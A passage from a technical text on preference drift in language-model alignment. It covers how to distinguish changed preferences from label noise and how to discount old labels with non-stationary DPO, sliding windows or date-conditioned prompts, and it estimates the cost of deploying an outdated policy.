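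When label dates are recorded, an algorithm by Brodkey and colleagues can also guarantee the optimal distortion bound for every recorded group at once, even if the groups overlap, as "the last month" and "the last year" would. The error for a group shrinks with the square root of the number of labels from it. On people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The proof assumes that the labellers come from the population the policy will serve, so it doesn't cover a change after the last label.

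Dates also matter because the responses change along with the preferences. If A comes from an old model and B from a new one, people may have compared A with C only in the early period and C with B only recently. No label then compares A with B directly, so the fitted gap between them is the early group's gap for A over C plus the current group's gap for C over B, or 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

The target also differs. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine several people's rewards that gives a well-defined training problem. They choose equal weights because unequal ones would count some people more than others. When rewards come from different dates, a weight of 1 on the current reward and 0 on earlier ones is also a weighted sum, and it treats no present user unfairly. Which date should count is a separate question, but the literature on pooled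 labels mostly measures success by closeness to the average. In the running example, a developer who recovered the average reward perfectly would raise the probability of A from 62.5% to 81.8%, although the optimum for current users is 26.9%.

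## Telling a change in preferences from noise in the labels

Dates let a developer compare labels from different periods, but a difference between periods isn't always a change in what people want. Labellers also misread, misclick and get bored. A single batch of undated labels can't separate these possibilities at all. In the half-and-half dataset, 62.5% of the labels favour A, and at least three histories would produce that share:

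- People mildly preferred A all along, by a gap of 0.51.
- Their gap was +4 for half the labels and −1 for the other half.
- Their gap was +4 throughout, but 37% of the labels recorded the wrong choice.

Training fits a gap of 0.51 in every case, and more labels would only make the estimate of the 62.5% share more precise. Random errors pull the fitted gap towards zero because they push the share towards 50%. Drift usually has the same effect. If preferences reverse, the labels from the two periods partly cancel. If the gap only weakens from +4 to +2, the pooled fit is 2.61, below the average of 3.

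The developer still needs to know the cause. If 37% of the labels are errors, current users strongly prefer A and the developer needs cleaner labels. If users' preferences reversed instead, current users prefer B, and cleaner labels from the same dates wouldn't help.

### Repeating the same comparison

The simplest check is to show a labeller the same two responses again. A changed answer proves little on its own. Someone with a fixed gap of 1 picks A 73% of the time, so two independent answers from that person differ 39% of the time. Repeats within a session provide a baseline. If the person picks A with probability p₁ in one session and p₂ in a later one, then

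rate of changed answers between sessions − average rate within sessions = (p₁ − p₂)².

If a labeller's preferences are stable and their error rate is steady, even if high, their answers to repeated questions will differ as often within a session as between sessions. A higher rate between sessions suggests that their preferences changed, unless they remembered their earlier answers when questions were repeated soon afterwards.

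Because the difference is squared, the check misses small changes. The excess is 51 percentage points in the running example, but only 1.2 points when a gap falls from 1 to 0.5. Detecting that smaller excess would take about 14,000 repeats of each kind.

In their kidney-allocation study, Keswani and colleagues repeated six comparisons both within and between sessions. They described each hypothetical patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. The six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them. The 404 participants departed from their usual answers 6 to 20% of the time, but this rate pools repeats within a session with repeats between sessions, so it doesn't separate noise in the labels from a change in preferences.

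Keswani and colleagues report that people changed their answers more often on comparisons they found harder, and take this as evidence against pure random noise. But someone with fixed preferences who chose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts would show the same pattern, because a choice is closest to a coin flip when the reward gap is small.

Repeat data on chatbot answers are scarcer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and kept the same favourite 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. A person for whom the reward gap stayed at 1.4 on every pair would also repeat 68% of choices. The paper reports no same-day repeats for comparison.

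Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied 44 cases from PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, in which one person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 cases to the lack of any real preference and only one to a genuine preference that hadn't settled. These attributions relied on judgements about the content, but one person scored the same exchange of hellos at 10, 50 and 100, which would be hard to explain as a change in values.

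### Fitting a separate model to each period

A developer can also fit a reward model to each period and measure how often the models rank pairs of responses differently. Models fitted to small samples will differ even if preferences haven't changed. With 100 labels for a pair whose reward gap is about 1, the fitted gap has a standard error of 0.23, so the fitted gaps from two periods have to differ by about 0.6 before the difference stands out from sampling error. Disagreement that grows with the time between periods is better evidence of drift, because sampling error alone doesn't grow that way.

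Keswani and colleagues found a weak trend of this kind. They fitted a logistic model to each participant's choices in each session, applied the models to 10,000 random comparisons, and measured the agreement between their predictions, corrected for chance. Agreement tended to be lower when the sessions were further apart (Spearman's ρ = −0.12, where −1 would mean that agreement always fell as the gap grew).

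They then split the participants at the median on two measures, the consistency of their answers to repeats and the agreement between their successive session models. This gave four groups:

| Participants | Answers to repeats | Session models | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | Stable | Stable | More reliance on the most important feature |
| 49 | Stable | Unstable | More reliance on the most important feature |
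| 55 | Unstable | Stable | Very little |
| 153 | Unstable | Unstable | Large shifts in the weight on each feature |

The answers from the group of 55 look most like noise, since they varied while the models fitted to them stayed much the same. Relying on repeats alone is risky, because the group of 49 gave steady answers to the six repeated comparisons while their models shifted. Keswani and colleagues say the growing reliance on one feature could come from mental fatigue or from people working out what they really think.

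The results from the 153 participants are the hardest to interpret. The measured change in the weights they put on features rose with session number (r = 0.74), but the measure is a running total of squared changes, so it can't fall, and noise would raise it even if preferences stayed the same.

The amount of noise can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) reports that some people's accuracy at labelling images changed considerably within one session of 200 images. Images have correct labels, so this was a change in error rate. A rising error rate shrinks every fitted gap towards zero. Unlike a change in preferences, a rise that affects everyone equally can't turn a majority for A into a majority for B, or make some gaps grow while others shrink.

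### Training on early labels and testing on later ones

If preferences are stable, a model trained on January's labels should predict June's about as well as February's. If its error rate keeps rising in later months, that suggests preferences are drifting.

In the kidney study, the 153 least stable participants showed such a rise in three of four tests. The regressions also show a rise for the most stable group in three of the four tests, but of less than one percentage point each time the number of comparisons since training doubled. So the decline in accuracy isn't confined to people who contradict themselves.

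When the training and test comparisons came from the same sessions, the error rate of the Bradley-Terry models was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Part of this difference results from the study's design, because Keswani and colleagues grouped people by how inconsistent their choices were, and inconsistent choices are harder to predict whatever causes them.

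The error rate would also rise if labelers became more careless over time. To check for this, a developer can train a second model on an equal number of late labels and test both models on other late labels. If both do badly, the late labels are noisy. If only the early model does badly, either preferences or the material has changed.

The text being compared also changes over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that language models trained on text from one year do worse on text from more distant years, especially later ones. Collecting new labels on the old pairs would separate a change in preferences from a change in the text, because the text in those pairs stays the same.

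People who finished all five sessions of the kidney study took a little over eight days on average. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods, but they can't test this with their data. The patients were also hypothetical, and the participants were lay people, who may choose differently from medical professionals.

### Adding time to the Bradley-Terry model

A developer with dated labels can also fit one Bradley-Terry model to all of them, with and without a term for time. A simple version is

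r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) + t · s(x,y),

where s(x,y) is the rate at which the reward for a response changes. Drift in the reward gap means that s differs between responses to the same prompt. If it is the same for all of them, it cancels and can't improve the fit.

The model with time has more parameters than the model without it, so it always fits the training labels at least as well. A fair comparison uses held-out labels or a statistical test that accounts for the extra parameters. Another useful check is to shuffle the dates and refit the model. If the shuffled dates predict held-out labels as well as the real ones, the dates don't help explain the labels. A model that is linear in t would miss preferences that change and then change back, so fitting a separate reward for each period is safer when there are enough labels.

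This check is far more sensitive than repeats when everyone's preferences move in the same direction. About 280 labels, split between the two dates, would typically be enough to detect the gap's fall from 1 to 0.5. But if half the labellers move towards A and half towards B, the overall share may not change, and the developer would need repeats or a separate fit for each labeller to detect the shift.

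### New labellers, instructions and responses

A difference between periods can pass all these checks and still have a cause other than drift, because other things often change at the same time.

| Change between periods | Effect on the labels | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| New labellers | The average moves although no individual has changed | Compare each labeller's early and late answers |
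| New instructions | The labels jump on the date of the change | Have the same people label some pairs under both versions |
| New responses | The gaps change because the comparisons do | Include the same fixed pairs in every batch |

Chatbot Arena shows how new and returning labellers can both contribute to a change in the labels. Chen and colleagues compared votes cast at least a month apart by the same identifier on the same pair of models, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 2.30 percentage points a month. The share also rose among newcomers' first votes, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. An identifier is based on a network address, so it may sometimes cover several people.

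New labellers can change the average rating even if they differ from the old ones only in consistency. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Demographic and psychological traits did not predict which raters would be inconsistent.

Comparing labels that different people gave at different times mixes changes in preferences with noise. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three people label the sentiment of tweets in Setswana. Agreement was almost perfect on tweets that they labelled within a minute of one another (κ = 0.98, where 1 is perfect) but only 0.65 when they labelled them more than a day apart. The lower agreement could come from drift, but two of the three also showed patterns that suggested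 they were labelling without paying much attention.

A jump between batches often has a specific cause. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), one annotator labelled 5.6% of recent research-paper items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, though the rate was flat within each batch. The annotators labelled the second batch after the researchers had analysed the first, so knowledge of the early results may have influenced them. Chen and colleagues allowed for similar jumps at all 56 changes to the Arena voting page, and the share of "both are bad" votes still rose by 1.03 points a month between changes.

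New responses can also look like drift in preferences if they are more alike than the earlier ones. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that Arena votes between two versions of one model are more decisive than a Bradley-Terry fit predicts, with log-odds 1.37 times as large. Voters seem to judge near-copies on the few details that differ. If early labels compared unrelated models and later ones compared versions of the same model, a gap of 1 in the log-odds would look like a gap of 1.37, and the better model's share of votes would rise from 73% to 80% with no change in anyone's preferences. The effect hardly changed when Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a separate score each week, so drift doesn't explain it. They caution that Arena scores whole models, so the same problem in reward models for single answers is only a hypothesis.

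Including the same comparisons in every batch helps with all three problems. For each model, Chen and colleagues used pairs without that model to estimate each month's shift in "both are bad" votes, then subtracted that shift from the model's results. This cut the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They note that repeating the exact prompts and answers would be stricter, since even unchanged models receive new prompts.

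### Response times

How long a labeller takes can help where the choice alone can't. In the random-walk model of choice that Echenique and colleagues used for anonymous labels, stronger preferences lead to faster answers. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a version of this model in which the reward gap has an exact formula. If a choice of A scores +1 and a choice of B scores −1, then

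reward gap = average score / (2 × average response time),

with time in the model's own units. The three histories that all gave 62.5% for A now look different:

| History | Labels for A | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gap of 0.51 | 62.5% | 0.24 |
| Change from +4 to −1 | 62.5% | 0.18 |
| Constant gap of +4, with 37% errors | 62.5% | 0.12 |

The last row assumes that labellers choose normally and then press the wrong button. Someone who clicks at random without reading has a different response time, and fast random clicks could be mistaken for strong preferences. Response times also include reading time, so a shift to longer model outputs could look like weaker preferences.

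Sun and colleagues trained models to infer a new person's reward from a few of that person's choices. On simulated people unlike those in the training data, GPT-2's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 87.5% when it also received response times. On real choices between foods, it rose from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 example choices. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also reports that using response times with choices improved on using choices alone for preferences between images.

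Sun and colleagues argue that binary labels are fundamentally insufficient for this task, but their proof applies to a simplified transformer that decodes the labels with one fixed linear map. Given enough labels from a person with stable preferences, a Bradley-Terry fit recovers the reward gaps. Response times are most useful when labels are few or come from a mixture of rewards. *ResponseRank* (2025) warns that the link between speed and preference strength is complicated in practice. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that reliable response times may be hard to collect.

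### Judgements that change after use

People sometimes revise a judgement because they have tried out the answer. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (*Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, 2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation straight away and again when a later email seems related to it. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Ratings of trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them (p = 0.045). Ratings of the other four qualities they tested did not change significantly, and the trust result would not be significant after correcting for five tests.

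One participant confidently passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed. The participant presumably wanted a true answer both times and knew more the second time, so this is neither noise nor a change in taste. For training, immediate and delayed labels still reflect different rewards, and repeating labels within a session wouldn't reveal the difference. The participants rated single conversations, so the study doesn't show how often people would change their minds about which of two answers is better.

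### How much preferences drift in practice

Few datasets allow any of these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items or dates the checks need. No published study appears to measure drift by following professional labellers over time. The Arena votes come closest to a drift study on deployed models, but the voters are self-selected members of the public and the data end in August 2024.

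Those votes put a fairly tight limit on how much average preferences between models changed. In 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of the votes that chose a winner, and with 95% confidence, that share moved by no more than 1.9 percentage points in either direction between January and mid-August. In log-odds, that is a change of at most about 0.09, compared with 5 in the running example. During 2023, the share fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level, but that estimate comes from far fewer votes and a small set of early models.

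The pooled share could still hide larger changes in particular preferences, such as a preference for shorter answers. At β = 0.1, even a 0.09 change in the reward gap between two responses shifts the odds between them under the optimal policy by a factor of about 2.5.

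## Weighting recent labels more heavily

If preferences changed while people were labelling, a developer who recorded when each label was made can keep the old labels but give them less weight. Son and colleagues (ICML 2025) do this with *non-stationary DPO* (NS-DPO), which adds one parameter to the DPO loss.

### The discounted loss

NS-DPO starts from a *dynamic Bradley-Terry model*, a kind of model that statisticians have also used to follow the changing strength of sports teams. A person who labels at date t prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ( r_t(x,y₁) − r_t(x,y₂) ). The labels come from dates 1 to T−1, and the goal is the policy that is optimal for the current reward, r_T. The loss is the sum over labels of

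−γ^(T−t−1) · log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ),

where t is the date of the label and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. A label from the last date has weight 1, one from the date before has weight γ, and so on. At γ = 1 this is ordinary DPO.

With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight every 13.5 dates, which is about two weeks if a date is a day and more than a year if it is a month. A value of γ therefore means little until the developer specifies the unit.

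Son and colleagues derive the loss as in DPO for one chosen date T, assuming that r_T is both the reward to optimize and the source of the labels. But the labels from date t came from r_t, so the loss wrongly uses them as if they came from r_T. The discount limits the resulting error but doesn't correct the assumption. NS-DPO is therefore pooled training with each date t weighted in proportion to n_t · γ^(T−t−1), where n_t is the number of labels from that date. The fitted gap between two responses is again the log-odds of the weighted average preference probability.

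The number of labels matters as much as their age. If an old labelling campaign collected ten times as many labels per date as a recent one, a discount of 0.95 per date takes 45 dates to cancel that advantage.

In each training step, NS-DPO multiplies the weight that DPO gives each label by the discount, so a surprising label from last week moves the policy more than an equally surprising one from last year.

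Son and colleagues assume that the prompt distribution and the reference policy don't vary with time. By the pointwise argument, the loss doesn't strictly need a fixed mix of prompts. The same argument implies that if all the labels for a prompt come from the same old date, an unrestricted policy would learn the old preference for that prompt whatever the value of γ. This is because the discount multiplies that prompt's whole loss by a constant, which doesn't move its minimum.

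Most preference datasets have only one or a few comparisons per prompt. NS-DPO can work on such data only because a real model shares parameters across prompts, so recent labels on some prompts change its behaviour on others. The same sharing caused problems when the prompt mix changed.

### Choosing the discount

We can see what γ does by extending the running example to 100 dates, with the same number of labels at each, and evaluating the policy at T = 101. People prefer A by a gap of 4 until some change date, and prefer B by a gap of 1 from that date on.

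Take γ = 0.95 and a change at date 51:

- share of the weight on old labels: γ^50 / (1 + γ^50) = 0.077 / 1.077 = 7.1%
- weighted share of labels for A: 0.071 · 0.982 + 0.929 · 0.269 = 32.0%
- fitted gap: log(0.320/0.680) = −0.75

With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy gives A 32.0% of the time, compared with 26.9% at the optimum for current users and 62.5% under ordinary DPO.

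If the change comes at date 81 instead, only 20 dates have the new preference. The old labels keep (γ^20 − γ^100) / (1 − γ^100) = 35% of the weight, and the fitted gap is +0.09, so training still favours A, which most current users like less. In this example, the fitted gap has the wrong sign whenever the old labels have more than 32.4% of the weight.

A smaller γ would fix the sign. In one of their experiments, Son and colleagues set γ from the change date, t_cp:

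γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − t_cp).

Under this rule, a label from the change date counts at most 1% as much as a label from the last date. The rule gives a discount factor of 0.906 for a change at date 51 and 0.758 for a change at date 81. For the change at date 81, labels from before the change keep 0.4% of the weight, and the fitted gap is −0.99, almost exactly the true value.

Weighting recent labels more heavily reduces the *effective sample size*, a standard measure of how many labels count. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For a long history, it comes to the number of labels from (1+γ)/(1−γ) dates. The last column of the table gives the approximate standard error of the fitted gap if each date has 20 comparisons of A with B.

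| γ | Fitted gap, change at date 51 | Fitted gap, change at date 81 | Effective number of dates | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | +0.51 | +1.65 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | −0.75 | +0.09 | 39 | 0.08 |
| 0.906 | −0.97 | −0.54 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 0.758 | −1.00 | −0.99 | 7 | 0.19 |

With 20 labels per date, getting the sign right is well worth the extra noise at γ = 0.758. With one label per date, the standard error would be about 0.84, nearly as large as the gap.

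The change-date rule needs a change date, which a developer would have to estimate and which doesn't exist if preferences moved gradually. For a change in the last five dates, the rule gives no usable γ, because the formula produces a negative value or divides by zero.

A developer who doesn't know the change date can hold out some of the newest labels, train with several values of γ, and keep the value that predicts those labels best. The comparison should use average log loss, because the share of correct predictions can be the same for models that fit different gaps. For a change at date 81, training with γ = 0.906 fits a gap of −0.54 and training with γ = 0.758 fits a gap of −0.99, but both models predict B and so get equally many labels right.

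### Learning error, tracking error and the regret bound

Son and colleagues also prove an upper bound on NS-DPO's *regret*, the expected current reward of the optimal policy minus that of the trained policy. With γ = 0.95 and a change at date 51, the trained policy gives B 68.0% of the time, while the optimal policy gives it 73.1% of the time. Current users value B one unit more than A, so the regret is 0.051.

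The proof splits the error in the policy's parameters into two parts. *Learning error* comes from having a finite number of labels and would exist even if preferences never changed. *Tracking error* comes from labels that reflect an earlier reward. In the example just given, the old labels raise the weighted share for A by 0.071 · (0.982 − 0.269), or 5.1 percentage points, and collecting more labels per date would not remove this increase. Lowering γ reduces tracking error but increases learning error.

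The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The policy is *log-linear*. It describes each response by d fixed features, and training sets only the d weights on them, roughly as if a developer trained just the last layer of a language model.
- The features and weights are bounded, and the reference policy's responses vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature.
- Each date has at least some minimum number of labels and at most some maximum, so the dataset grows only by adding dates.
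- The developer knows a *variation budget*, B, an upper limit on the total distance that the optimal weights move from date to date.

The budget doesn't restrict when the movement happens or how suddenly. If the developer sets γ = 1 − √( B/(dT) ), the regret is at most of order

d · √B · n^(−1/4),

leaving out logarithmic factors, where n is the number of labels. According to Son and colleagues, standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when the reward is fixed. So halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels with drift but only four times as many without it.

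The slower rate follows from the effective sample size. As the history gets longer, this choice of γ moves towards 1, and the effective number of dates, about 2√(dT/B), grows like √n. Estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective number of labels, so it shrinks like n^(-1/4).

The bound shrinks with more data only if B grows more slowly than √n. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n, so the bound gets larger as the history gets longer.

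There is also a problem with late changes. Suppose people switch from preferring A to preferring B on the very last labelled date. However long the history, only that date's labels reflect the new preference, and the assumptions cap their number. No method could then drive the regret to zero in general, yet the stated bound goes to zero as dates accumulate, because B stays the same. The tracking part of the proof averages the drift over all T dates. This step is valid if the drift is spread evenly but not if it is concentrated at the end, so the n^(−1/4) rate can't hold for every pattern of drift that the budget allows. (The budget even includes change after the last label, about which the labels contain no information.)

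Similar guarantees are easier to get in *bandit* problems, where a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees the result, and its mistakes in every round count toward its total regret. A late change affects only the last few rounds of that total. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) cites d · B^(1/3) · K^(2/3) as the best general bound on total regret over K rounds when rewards are linear in d features, and improves on it when the rewards have little random variation. With a fixed budget B, the average regret per round under the general bound falls like K^(−1/3).

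Bandit algorithms can also work without knowing the total amount of change in advance. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, study a learner that picks two options each round and sees only which one a person prefers. Their algorithm detects changes by starting fresh copies of a simpler learner at random times. For a fixed total amount of change, its average regret, measured by Borda scores, falls like T^(−1/4) over T rounds. The average regret of an earlier method, which needed to know the total, fell only like T^(−1/8).

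Detecting a change in this way requires new comparisons, which a developer with a finished dataset can't request. But Suk and Agarwal also have a more sensible way to count changes than a variation budget. In one version of their bound, a change counts only once every option has done badly over some stretch of time, whereas a variation budget counts every shift in preferences, even one that later reverses completely.

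The budget formula for γ may not be usable on a language model. In the running example, with one weight for each response, the change from +4 to −1 moves the weights a distance of 3.54, which gives a reasonable γ of 0.868. But the formula divides by the number of features, d, and the last hidden layer of Llama-2-7b, the model in Son and colleagues' experiments, has 4,096 features. The same distance would give γ = 0.997, and with a change at date 81 the old labels would keep 78% of the weight. The language-model experiments used other values of γ.

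### Experiments with simulated drift

Keswani and colleagues argue for longitudinal data, which can show whether and how preferences change. Son and colleagues instead built datasets in which they controlled the drift. Each dataset has 100 dates, and the test is at date 101.

The synthetic experiment matches the theory most closely, with eight parameters, 16 responses and 20 labels per date. The true parameters stay fixed for 33 dates, rotate over the next 33 and then stay fixed again. The other three experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They differ in where the changing labels come from:

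- *Country opinions.* The labels follow survey answers from the United States at first and shift gradually to those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. Son and colleagues kept answers whose popularity differed between the two countries by at least 20 percentage points.
- *Switched reward models.* One reward model, PairRM, labels responses from the UltraFeedback dataset until date 51, 66 or 81, and another, ArmoRM, takes over from then on. The two disagree on between 50% and 100% of the training pairs, depending on the version of the dataset.
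- *Helpfulness to safety.* The labels for a set of risky prompts first follow a helpfulness score and later a safety score, with either a sudden or a gradual change.

The measure in all four is *reward accuracy*, the share of test pairs for which the policy's implicit reward is higher for the response preferred at date 101. Guessing would score 50%.

| Experiment | γ | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
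| Synthetic | 0.3 to above 0.97 | NS-DPO above 80% for γ from 0.5 to 0.97; ordinary DPO lowest |
| Country opinions | 0.95 | NS-DPO above 60%, DPO and IPO around 55% |
| Switched reward models | 0.95 | NS-DPO ahead by up to about 20 points |
| Helpfulness to safety, sudden | Set from the change date | NS-DPO ahead by up to about 20 points |
| Helpfulness to safety, gradual | Two values | NS-DPO ahead of DPO by over 10 points |

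NS-DPO and DPO differed most when the change came late and affected most of the pairs. In the switched-reward experiment, the two did about equally well when the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. NS-DPO also matched DPO when nothing changed. That dataset had 10,000 labels, so a discount of 0.95 left an effective sample of about 3,900, which was apparently still enough.

A wide range of γ values worked in the synthetic experiment partly because preferences had been stable for the last 34 dates, so even γ = 0.97 leaves only about 9% of the weight on the first 33. The choice of γ would matter more if preferences had changed more recently.

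In the switched-reward experiment, γ = 0.95 succeeded even with a change at date 81, where it fails in the running example. This is probably because the old and new labels in the experiment were about equally decisive. When the second reward model reverses every label of the first, the new labels outweigh old labels that have 35% of the weight. In the running example, the old preference is much stronger than the new one, so the old labels still determine the result with a 35% share. A developer whose early labels were more lopsided than the recent ones will probably need a lower γ than these experiments suggest.

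Son and colleagues used the true change date to set γ for the sudden change from helpfulness to safety. The result therefore shows how NS-DPO performs with a well-chosen discount, and a developer who has to estimate the date may do worse. The switched-reward experiment is a fairer test in this respect because it used the same γ for all three change dates.

Reward accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the text that the trained models write, and the experiments didn't measure it either. Accuracy also depends only on the sign of the fitted reward gap, not its size. Gaps of −0.05 and −1 both rank B above A, but at β = 1 the policy with the first gap produces A 49% of the time and the policy with the second produces it 27% of the time.

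It also leaves out the reference policy. Son and colleagues fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred responses in the dataset, as is usual, and did not indicate that they discounted the old ones at that stage. In the running example with a change at date 81, 84% of the preferred responses are A, so a reference policy that imitates them favors A by about 5.2 to 1. NS-DPO with γ = 0.758 then fits a gap of −0.99, which scores perfectly on reward accuracy, but at β = 1 the trained policy still gives A 66% of the time. The experiments on Llama-2-7b used β = 0.1, which makes the reference policy matter much less. A developer who trains with a larger β should also discount the data for the reference model.

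### Sliding windows

A simpler method is to train only on labels from the last w dates. In the synthetic experiment, this sliding window reached about the same final accuracy as NS-DPO when w was 33, just under the 34 dates of the final stable stretch. It needed more training steps, which Son and colleagues attribute to discarding the earlier labels entirely. A window of 10 dates reached similar final accuracy but trained even more slowly. Accuracy fell when windows were long enough to include conflicting labels.

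A window of 33 dates has the same effective sample size as a discount of γ = 0.941.

| Change date | Fitted gap, window of 33 dates | Fitted gap, γ = 0.941 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | −1.00 | −0.84 |
| 81 | +0.20 | −0.08 |

If the window fits inside the stable period, it removes the old labels completely, while the discount always leaves them some influence. If the window is longer than the stable period, it counts old and new labels equally, and the discount does better.

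When the developer knows the date of a sudden change, the window works better. For a change at date 81, training on the last 20 dates gives a gap of exactly −1 with a standard error of 0.11. The change-date rule gives −0.99 with a larger standard error of 0.19, because it also discounts most of the labels that came after the change. The discount is more attractive when preferences drift gradually or the date is uncertain.

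### Putting the date in the prompt

Another option is to add the date to each prompt, train with ordinary DPO, and then run the trained model with the current date in the prompt. In principle this is more appealing than a discount, since there is no γ to choose and the model can learn a separate preference for each period while still learning from old labels whatever has stayed the same.

Giving the model the date barely helped in the country-opinion experiment, where Son and colleagues found no significant difference from ordinary DPO. Date 101 never appears in training, so the model has to extrapolate from the dates it has seen. It also has to learn from the labels that the date matters, whereas the discount builds that in. The result comes from one small model on one type of data, and larger models might make better use of a date.

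### Robust training without dates

Some methods protect against unreliable labels without using dates. Son and colleagues compare their bound with the one for noise-robust DPO, a 2024 method that assumes a known share of labels record the wrong choice. Noise-robust DPO also achieves the n^(−1/4) rate, but it corrects for wrong labels rather than changed preferences. If a share ε of labels are wrong, the corrected share for A is (p̄ − ε)/(1 − 2ε). This correction always strengthens the majority view in the data, even if that view is outdated. Applied to the half-and-half dataset with ε = 0.37, it turns 62.5% into 98%. That is right if the labels are noisy, but if preferences reversed instead, it moves the policy further from the 26.9% that suits current users.

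*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses shifts in preference between regions and demographic groups, as well as "evolving cultural trends". Distributionally robust training minimizes the worst loss over a set of distributions near the training data. This set does not distinguish older preferences from newer ones, which limits the method's use for drift. In the half-and-half dataset, a range of shares that covers both the pooled 62.5% and the current 26.9% must also include 50%, and the worst-case loss is then smallest at a gap of zero. The policy would give A half the time, which is better for current users than 62.5%, but using the labels' dates could bring it much closer to their preferences.

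### Related methods since NS-DPO

*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) adds a time weight to the DPO loss and lets β vary with time, but it measures time in conversation turns. The goal is to stop a model from relying too heavily on earlier parts of a dialogue after the context has changed. The partition function still cancels because both responses in a pair answer the same context at the same turn.

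Discounting a label changes how much it counts, while varying β by labelling date would change how far the policy should move for a given reward gap. With β = 2, labels from the current users would imply log-odds of −0.5 between A and B instead of −1. If labels for the same pair had different values of β, they would imply different policies even when they came from the same reward. *Overcoming State Inertia* acknowledges that a time-varying β changes the standard DPO objective and defends the choice on empirical grounds.

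Methods for *continual alignment*, which update a model repeatedly as new preference data arrive, are often designed to retain earlier preferences, whereas NS-DPO gives them less weight. According to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026), methods such as CPPO and COPR use weights to control how far new preferences override old ones, in order to retain what the model learned earlier. Another method, LifeAlign, consolidates recent preferences into a longer-term memory. Retention is useful if the old preferences still hold, but in the running example it would keep pulling the policy back towards A.

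The survey also raises the question of whether broad safety constraints should take priority over newer, local preferences. NS-DPO can't distinguish the two because its weights depend only on a label's date. A two-year-old label marking a refusal as better than advice on robbing a shop loses weight as fast as a two-year-old label about the length of a summary. A developer who expects safety judgements to last longer than tastes in style could use a γ closer to 1 for the safety labels, but would then have two discounts to choose.

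## Costing an outdated policy and retraining it

Discounting old labels can't correct for preference changes that happen after the last label is collected, and preferences can keep changing while a model is in use. A developer then has to decide whether the deployed policy is bad enough to replace and, if so, which model to retrain from.

### The exact cost

The proof of the RLHF optimum showed that every policy's score falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. If we judge a deployed policy π by the current reward, r_T, the shortfall is

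cost = β KL(π‖π*_T).

It doesn't matter how the developer arrived at π, so the formula covers a policy trained on old labels, one trained on pooled labels and one with no preference training at all. In the running example, with current rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B and β = 1, it gives:

| Deployed policy | Probability of A | Expected current reward | KL from reference | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
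| Current users' optimum | 26.9% | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0 |
| Reference policy | 50.0% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.12 |
| Trained on evenly pooled labels | 62.5% | 0.375 | 0.032 | 0.343 | 0.28 |
| Early labellers' optimum | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.603 | −0.585 | 1.21 |

Both trained policies do worse than the untouched reference policy, and the early optimum costs ten times as much as skipping preference training altogether.

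Of the 1.21, only 0.71 is reward that current users miss out on. The other 0.49 is extra KL penalty, because the early policy moved far from the reference in a direction that the current reward doesn't justify. Whether that part matters depends on why the developer wanted a penalty. If it protects against errors in the reward model or keeps the text varied, a needless move away from the reference is a real loss. If β was chosen only to keep training stable, expected reward is the better measure.

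Old training can still help by one measure but not by the other. Suppose current users still prefer A, but by less than the early labellers did. The early optimum then gives them more expected reward than the reference policy does, however small the remaining reward gap, but it has a higher *score* than the reference only if that gap is above 1.25.

With many prompts, the cost is the average of the single-prompt costs, weighted by how often people send each prompt now. So the mix of prompts affects the cost of an outdated policy even when it doesn't affect the optimum. If preferences have changed on a tenth of today's prompts, the overall cost is a tenth of the average cost on those prompts.

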